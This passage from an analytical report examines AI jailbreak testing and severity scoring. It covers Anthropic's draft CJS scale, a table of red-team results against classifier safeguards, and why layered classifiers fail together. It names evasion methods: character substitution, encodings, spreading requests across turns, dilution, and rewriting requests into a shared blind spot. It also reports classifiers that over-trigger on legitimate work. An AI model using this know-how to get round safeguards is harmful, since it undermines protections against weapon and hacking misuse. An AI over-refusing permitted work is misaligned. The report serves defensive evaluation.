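The June dispute was partly about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, and there was no agreed way to measure severity. Anthropic's July post includes an early draft of a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos models to defenders. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

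| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help beyond the tools an attacker already has | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The range of targets and attacks the method works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to get from the method to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
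| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the method | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Reviewers can raise the level given by the sum but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known weaknesses that makes the risk worse.

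Anthropic describes the scale as roughly logarithmic, with each level several times as serious as the one before. This makes sense of adding the scores. If each point multiplies the risk by some factor $k$, and $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$ are the four scores, the total risk is proportional to

$$k^{\,g+b+w+d} = k^{g}\cdot k^{b}\cdot k^{w}\cdot k^{d}$$

A zero on one axis then multiplies the risk by 1, so it doesn't change the score from the other axes. This is acceptable for discoverability, because someone who has a secret method can still do harm with it. Capability gain needs its own rule, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new adds no risk.

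The sum can still produce odd rankings. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and $k$ is 2. A public, easy and very broad jailbreak that gives only slight help scores $1+4+4+4=13$. A secret one that is easy to use once known and gives expert-level help with a single critical flaw scores $4+0+4+0=8$. The first would count as 32 times as serious ($2^5$), which seems wrong if the flaw is in software that hospitals and banks depend on. The power to raise a level is meant for such cases, but it leaves the most serious decisions to someone's judgement.

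Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run code on other people's servers. In the first two of three imagined cases, someone jailbreaks an AI model in December 2021 and the model finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the capability gain is large. If the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, its breadth would be 0, but reviewers could still raise the final level because Anthropic names a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

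In the third case, someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in each case, and the cases differ only in what the attacker could do without the jailbreak.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated less severe if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, even though the world would have become more dangerous. This comparison is a sensible way to decide how urgently Anthropic should fix a jailbreak, but a government assessing the danger of AI-assisted hacking would need a different measure.

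The scale would not have settled the dispute over Amazon's report. Anthropic found no capability gain, which makes the technique CJS-0 even though it used plain requests that anyone could make. An official who thought the technique could uncover flaws that other models couldn't find would score it high on the first axis and probably on breadth too. But both sides would have known exactly what to test, which would have been some improvement on arguing over the word "jailbreak".

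The scale also fits cybersecurity better than other areas. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain only if it helps experts, while the people who built Anthropic's first classifiers worried mostly about a novice who needs help with every step of making a weapon.

### Who assigns the scores

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that AI companies grade jailbreaks of their own products, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to grade them low because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for several of these companies, and reports that the companies listen to findings but dispute their severity. He and Barton-Cooper support the CJS scale as a shared public standard. They also want researchers to be able to appeal a company's grade to an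 independent expert. The company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the override would have to appear in published statistics.

The rule against lowering a level prevents a company from arguing a bad result down afterwards, but a company that wants a low result can still score low from the start. Capability gain is the easiest part to score low, because someone has to choose the comparison tools and the difficulty of the test problems. A method that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score 0 for discoverability, while a published one gets the maximum, so a researcher who goes public to dispute a low grade also makes the jailbreak more severe.

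Resilient Cyber compares the CJS scale with CVSS, which scores ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide what to fix first, although the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. The CJS scale also leaves out where the AI is used, though the same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer service chatbot than in an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

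The newsletter suggests that an industry body such as OWASP, a software security organisation, should run the scale instead. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own AI scoring project and acknowledges the bias. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Its four axes for severity largely overlap with Anthropic's, but Anthropic has no direct equivalent of depth, which distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single question from those that last through a conversation or a long task. This distinction is useful because a jailbreak can do one without the other, as when AISI succeeded against Fable 5 on single questions but not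 reliably on long tasks. A government assessment would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but after June, Anthropic might not regard the government as a neutral judge either.

For now, the best outside check is probably the reporting programme that Anthropic opened for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants from disclosing even repaired ones without permission, so outsiders have much less chance of challenging a grade there.

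### Safeguard changes up to Fable 5.2

Shortly before the withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic made the model's hidden limits on frontier AI development visible and apologised. It told Fortune (2026) that people might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The retrained biology classifier of August 2026 mainly helped people with questions about health and education. Anthropic still sent work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. The company had a stronger reason for caution in biology than in the Amazon case, because its own tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

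Fable 5.1 followed in September with changes to the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* instead describes a 60% reduction in false positives, which is a different measure because some interventions are correct. Anthropic writes in the system card that it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, but that the safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The wider margin and the drop in false positives can both be true if the classifiers have become more accurate. Fable 5.1's classifiers still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

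The same document reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. If that means the top level of the CJS scale, the statement does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks. Anthropic presumably did the grading.

There was also less outside testing of the safeguards before this launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI, which had attacked Fable 5's final safeguards in June, could no longer influence the new ones before release. Anthropic also planned to offer business customers a version of its safeguards later in the year that keeps their data in cloud storage they control. This would replace the 30-day retention that some of them had objected to. Comparable figures for the safeguards on Fable 5.2 do not appear to be public.

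## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The 2025 and 2026 tests differed in who attacked, what the attackers could see, and what counted as success. The table lists the main tests, roughly by date.

| System and date | Testers and access | Effort | What counted as success | Result | Altered characters or long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, by early 2025 | 183 invited outsiders who knew the design | About 4,720 hours | One method for all ten questions, at half the usual detail | None | No successful attack used many-shot jailbreaking |
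| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Anyone, with instant grading | Over 10,000 hours | One method for all eight questions | One, and one borderline case | Encodings among the successes, without a rate |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | AISI and CAISI, with scores and design details | Not published | A universal jailbreak | Found, after which Anthropic restructured the safeguards | Character substitution named as a weakness, without a rate |
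| Unnamed system, reported December 2025 | AISI's experts | Over 7 hours | A universal jailbreak for biology | Found | No separate figure |
| Cascade without a probe, reported January 2026 | Bounty participants | 569,000 attempts | At least six of eight questions, at half the usual detail | Five, and universal jailbreaks by experts outside the bounty | No separate figure |
| Cascade with a probe, reported January 2026 | Bounty participants | 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours | The same | One | No separate figure |
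| Stand-in for Fable 5, June 2026 | Public bounty, without programming access | About 100,000 attempts, or 1,000 hours | A jailbreak for most or all hacking tasks, or for one | None for most or all, two for one | No separate figure |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | AISI, on the final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Open-ended | Answers to single questions, some steps of longer tasks | Long tasks reported separately from single questions |
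| Fable 5, June 2026 | Pliny the Liberator | Unknown | His own judgement | Disputed | Both reported, neither isolated |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's researchers | Not published | Not published | Flaws that weaker models also found | Neither mentioned in public accounts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026 | AISI, with inside information | Often within hours | A universal jailbreak for cybersecurity | Found in every round | No separate figure |
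| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | FAR.AI, an outside group | 1,500 prepared attacks | Over 75% of harmful requests in one subject | None | Altered characters included, but headline results combined |

The government institutes' experts generally got further in hours or days than bounty participants did in hundreds of thousands of attempts. They found universal jailbreaks in three of their four cases and a partial one in the fourth, where AISI was still working when the model was released. Skill and inside information probably both helped, but no test measured their effects separately.

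Similar definitions of success can lead to different classifications of the same method. A method that gets sufficiently detailed answers to exactly six of eight questions (75%) counts as a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's bounty, but it would narrowly miss the standard in *AI Security Leaderboard*, where a universal jailbreak has to work on more than 75% of the requests in a subject.

The kind of attack matters even more. FAR.AI also tested two older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found no universal jailbreak in either. AISI had found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's test, and Opus 4.8's safeguards allow some of the simpler hacking work, so the results don't strictly conflict. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adjust to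 the model's responses, while AISI's experts and Anthropic's attacker could both adjust their attacks.

No test in the table gives a success rate for altered characters or long conversations alone. The closest figure is Franco's 0.04% for fixed disguises on Fable 5, which again excludes attackers who adapt.

### Why layers fail together

Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, both miss the same request 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from a shared blind spot, such as a way of writing that neither met in training. The blind spot covers 5% of all harmful requests, and both layers miss everything in it. Each layer also misses another 5% of the total, spread independently over the other 95% of requests. The share that gets past both is

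$$0.05 + 0.95\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^2 \approx 5.3\%$$

The shared blind spot accounts for nearly all of that. Adding a third layer with the same weakness and the same 10% miss rate would reduce the total only to 5.0%. Adding one that misses 40% of requests, but independently of the other layers, would reduce it to 2.1%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about AI safety methods. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when the failures are independent, and once in ten when they coincide perfectly. They compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failures. They say researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over a more reliable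 one that fails in the same conditions. They were writing mostly about how to train models, but the same arithmetic applies to classifiers.

The assumption that checks share half of all misses is not extreme. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 on a set of difficult cases allow a rough estimate of the shared misses, if a single blind spot explains all the overlap between the model's prompt check and answer check. In biology, the blind spot would cover about 4.8% of the cases, which is 39% of the prompt check's misses and 46% of the answer check's. In cybersecurity, it would cover about 19% of the cases, which is 77% of the prompt check's misses and 96% of the answer check's.

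Even the 5.3% is an average over requests that nobody has adapted to the defences. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can rewrite every request to fall inside it, and then neither layer offers any protection. So a low miss rate on a fixed test set is weak evidence that the layers would stop an attacker who keeps trying.

Similar training data is one possible cause of such a blind spot. Anthropic trained its 2025 input and output classifiers on examples that a model wrote from one list of rules, so a disguise missing from those examples was new to both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a wider version of this problem, in which AI systems of common origin write, defend and test a piece of software. The second system tends to miss the flaws that the first tends to introduce, and the third never tests for them. Anthropic's safeguards are partly similar, since Claude models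 have written training examples, served as the base for classifiers, graded answers and carried out automated attacks. If all of them misjudge the same strange text, the test results will look better than they should.

Layers trained on the same data can still make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the same collection of exchanges as their text classifiers, yet its errors were fairly independent of theirs. A layer's errors seem to depend on its input as well as its training data.

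Text preparation is another possible cause. If one program cleans, shortens or decodes a message before passing it to every classifier, a mistake in that program affects them all, however different they are. Other software faults can have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding system worked as jailbreaks during development, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. The configuration errors that AISI found at OpenAI had a similar effect.

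Layers can also share a weakness if they read the same part of the conversation. Two classifiers that each read only the latest exchange will both miss requests spread across several exchanges, and two that read the full history are both vulnerable to dilution. It is probably safer for one layer to read the latest exchange and another the whole conversation.

Account review covers more than any other layer, but it isn't fully independent of the classifiers either. It relies partly on their flags, and a request that they all miss produces no flag.

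### What a clean test proves

When a test finds no universal jailbreak, the result still limits how easy one can be to find. Let $\lambda$ be the average number of discoveries per hour of attack. If every hour is alike and independent of the others, the chance of finding nothing in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of $\lambda = \ln 20 / T$, or about $3/T$. After 1,000 hours without a discovery, the bound is about one discovery per 333 hours. If discoveries were more frequent than that, a test of this length would have had a greater than 95% chance of finding at least one.

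A 1,000-hour test without a discovery can't rule out that one full-time attacker would make one in about two months on average, since 333 hours is a little over eight weeks of work at 40 hours a week. To lower the bound to one discovery per 10,000 hours, a company would need about 30,000 hours of testing without one.

A long test that finds one vulnerability can be just as reassuring as a shorter test that finds none. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final redesign in 1,736 hours, and the same method gives an upper bound of about one per 366 hours. That is slightly lower than the bound from 1,000 hours with none.

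Hours from different tests are not quite comparable because they were measured differently. For Fable 5, Anthropic inferred "on the order of 1,000 hours" from the number of attempts on the stand-in. In the tests of the redesign, total hours came from usage logs, but participants themselves reported how long each successful attack had taken.

The same calculation applies to FAR.AI's test, with prepared attacks in place of hours. None of the 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI assembled at random was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If those attacks were a fair sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of universal attacks in the pool is 0.3%. But the pool contained over 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal. FAR.AI converted its own bound into a cost to get its estimate of $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "not a certificate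 of safety".

Attackers differ in skill, so the assumption that every hour is alike doesn't hold. In the public demonstration of 2025, about 98% of participants didn't pass a single level. If 950 of a test's 1,000 hours came from people with no realistic chance, only 50 useful hours would remain, and the bound would become one discovery per 17 skilled hours. FAR.AI's results on the weaker models give an idea of how much skill can matter. Of the attacks that experts assembled against Grok 4.5, 77% were universal, compared with 6.3% of random attacks made from the same building blocks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%.

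Attackers also learn as they work, so the hours aren't independent. A jailbreak might take 100 hours of continuous work, with each step depending on the one before. One person who keeps going will find it, but fifty people who each stop after 20 hours will not, even though they spend 1,000 hours in total. The only attack on Anthropic's single-exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours. Before the launch of Fable 5, Trajectory Labs had an attack that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five more days to adapt it to the final version. Counting only the time spent on the final version would leave out the work that taught the testers most of what they knew.

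People may also give up because a test is hard. Anthropic turned its private bounty for Fable 5 into hourly paid work, partly to keep participants interested. That was sensible, because people put less and less serious effort into a prize that nobody seems able to win, and the system then looks more secure than it is. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that examining a layered defence one layer at a time revealed weaknesses that ordinary attacks on the whole system had missed, and warned that time-limited red-teaming could severely overestimate security.

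Defenders also learn, and when a company repairs a weakness, attackers may have to start again. But hours of testing that found no bypass in the old version no longer count in full for the new one. Fable 5, for example, had a new cybersecurity classifier within a month of its launch.

Tests that report a success rate above zero avoid some of these problems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from the company that ran the Fable 5 bounties, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the rate for help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Attempts aren't independent, but if they were, an attacker would reach an even chance of success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. The rates still allow a comparison between models, which two results of zero would not. The tracker's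 headline rate combines single-message and multi-turn attacks.

### Two standards of success

Classifier stacks fail the stricter of two possible standards, which is that no one ever gets through, because someone always does. AISI had broken every system it had tested by December 2025, and outside experts broke a cascade after Anthropic's bounty had found no universal jailbreak in it.

This standard treats a system that can be broken in ten minutes the same as one that takes a specialist a hundred hours to break. Nearly every lock and alarm would also fail it. The companies use a more modest standard, under which safeguards succeed if they make attacks slow, narrow and easy to detect. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and that it would quickly update its defences if a universal jailbreak became public.

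AISI's biology tests provide fairly good evidence that attacks on the best-defended systems now take longer, since the time needed rose from minutes to hours. But only the first attacker has to spend that time. If someone finds a jailbreak in 30 hours and shares it with 100 people, that works out to 18 minutes per person. How much the delay helps therefore depends on how soon the company notices and fixes the weakness, and companies rarely publish how long this takes.

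Whether attacks have become narrower depends on the system. The jailbreaks that testers found before the launch for Fable 5 and its stand-in were narrow or partial, but AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were universal.

Detection has the least public evidence. AISI's attempts to bypass OpenAI's earlier safeguards set off many moderation flags, but no company has published how many real attackers it catches before they succeed. Any such figure would also leave out attackers the company never noticed.

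The value of these partial successes depends on the harm. If each attack does limited damage, as with many computer crimes, stopping 95% of them prevents most of the damage. If a single successful attack could start an epidemic, it matters whether anyone succeeds at all. If 100 serious attackers each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Slowness and narrowness still have some value even then, because a novice would need far more than one or two correct answers.

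Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with its method would cost about $58. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 do little to stop someone who wants help that Grok can also give. They matter most for abilities that only the best-protected models have, and they matter less as other models gain those abilities.

The modest standard is better for comparing systems because it can distinguish a serious obstacle from a token one, but it is also easier to adjust after the fact. Anthropic's headline claim in early 2025 concerned a single method that answers every question. Its claim for Fable 5 concerned several days of attack by top experts, and its claim for Fable 5.1 concerned the absence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Each may have been reasonable at the time, but outsiders can't use the three to tell whether the safeguards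 improved. A common severity scale would help. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed one in November 2026 that grades capability gains, scope and ease of use.

### Who supplied the evidence

In eight of the table's twelve rows, the company that built the system made the result public. These rows include AISI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their system cards. The public account of Amazon's test comes from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose. The other three results came from AISI's trends report, which doesn't name the system, from Pliny, whose claim Anthropic disputes, and from FAR.AI. FAR.AI's is therefore the only undisputed outside result in the table for which the tested systems are named.

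The outside testers aren't entirely separate from the companies. Gray Swan runs bounties for Anthropic and also publishes results on its models. Cunningham and colleagues thank AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of their system. This work gives testers access and experience, but a group that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Companies publish results that reflect badly on them. Anthropic reported AISI's early success against Fable 5 on launch day, and OpenAI disclosed that AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. But the way they present these results can mislead. Simula found that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 disclosed several declines in safety but placed them beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models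 compare with competitors'. Anthropic also put the universal jailbreaks of the 2025 cascade in a footnote, where they are easy to miss.

More outside measurements are appearing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a company can't score well simply by blocking more. Most of the bounties in the table measured only the refusal of harmful requests.

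There are good reasons to keep jailbreak methods secret. A published jailbreak helps attackers until the company fixes the weakness, and sometimes it still works on other models after that. FAR.AI published shortened examples and gave the full transcripts only to the affected companies. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in the training data of the models it tests.

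But because of the secrecy, outside reviewers can't tell whether two testers found the same weakness or different ones, or whether a repair fixed a general problem or only the reported example. They also can't repeat a test that found nothing, such as the test of 30 unnamed public jailbreaks on Fable 5.

Companies could disclose more without helping attackers write working prompts. For each broad class of attack, they could publish the number of attempts, how many the model refused, how many the classifiers blocked and how many produced real help. They could also publish the number of false positives on harmless text of the same kind.
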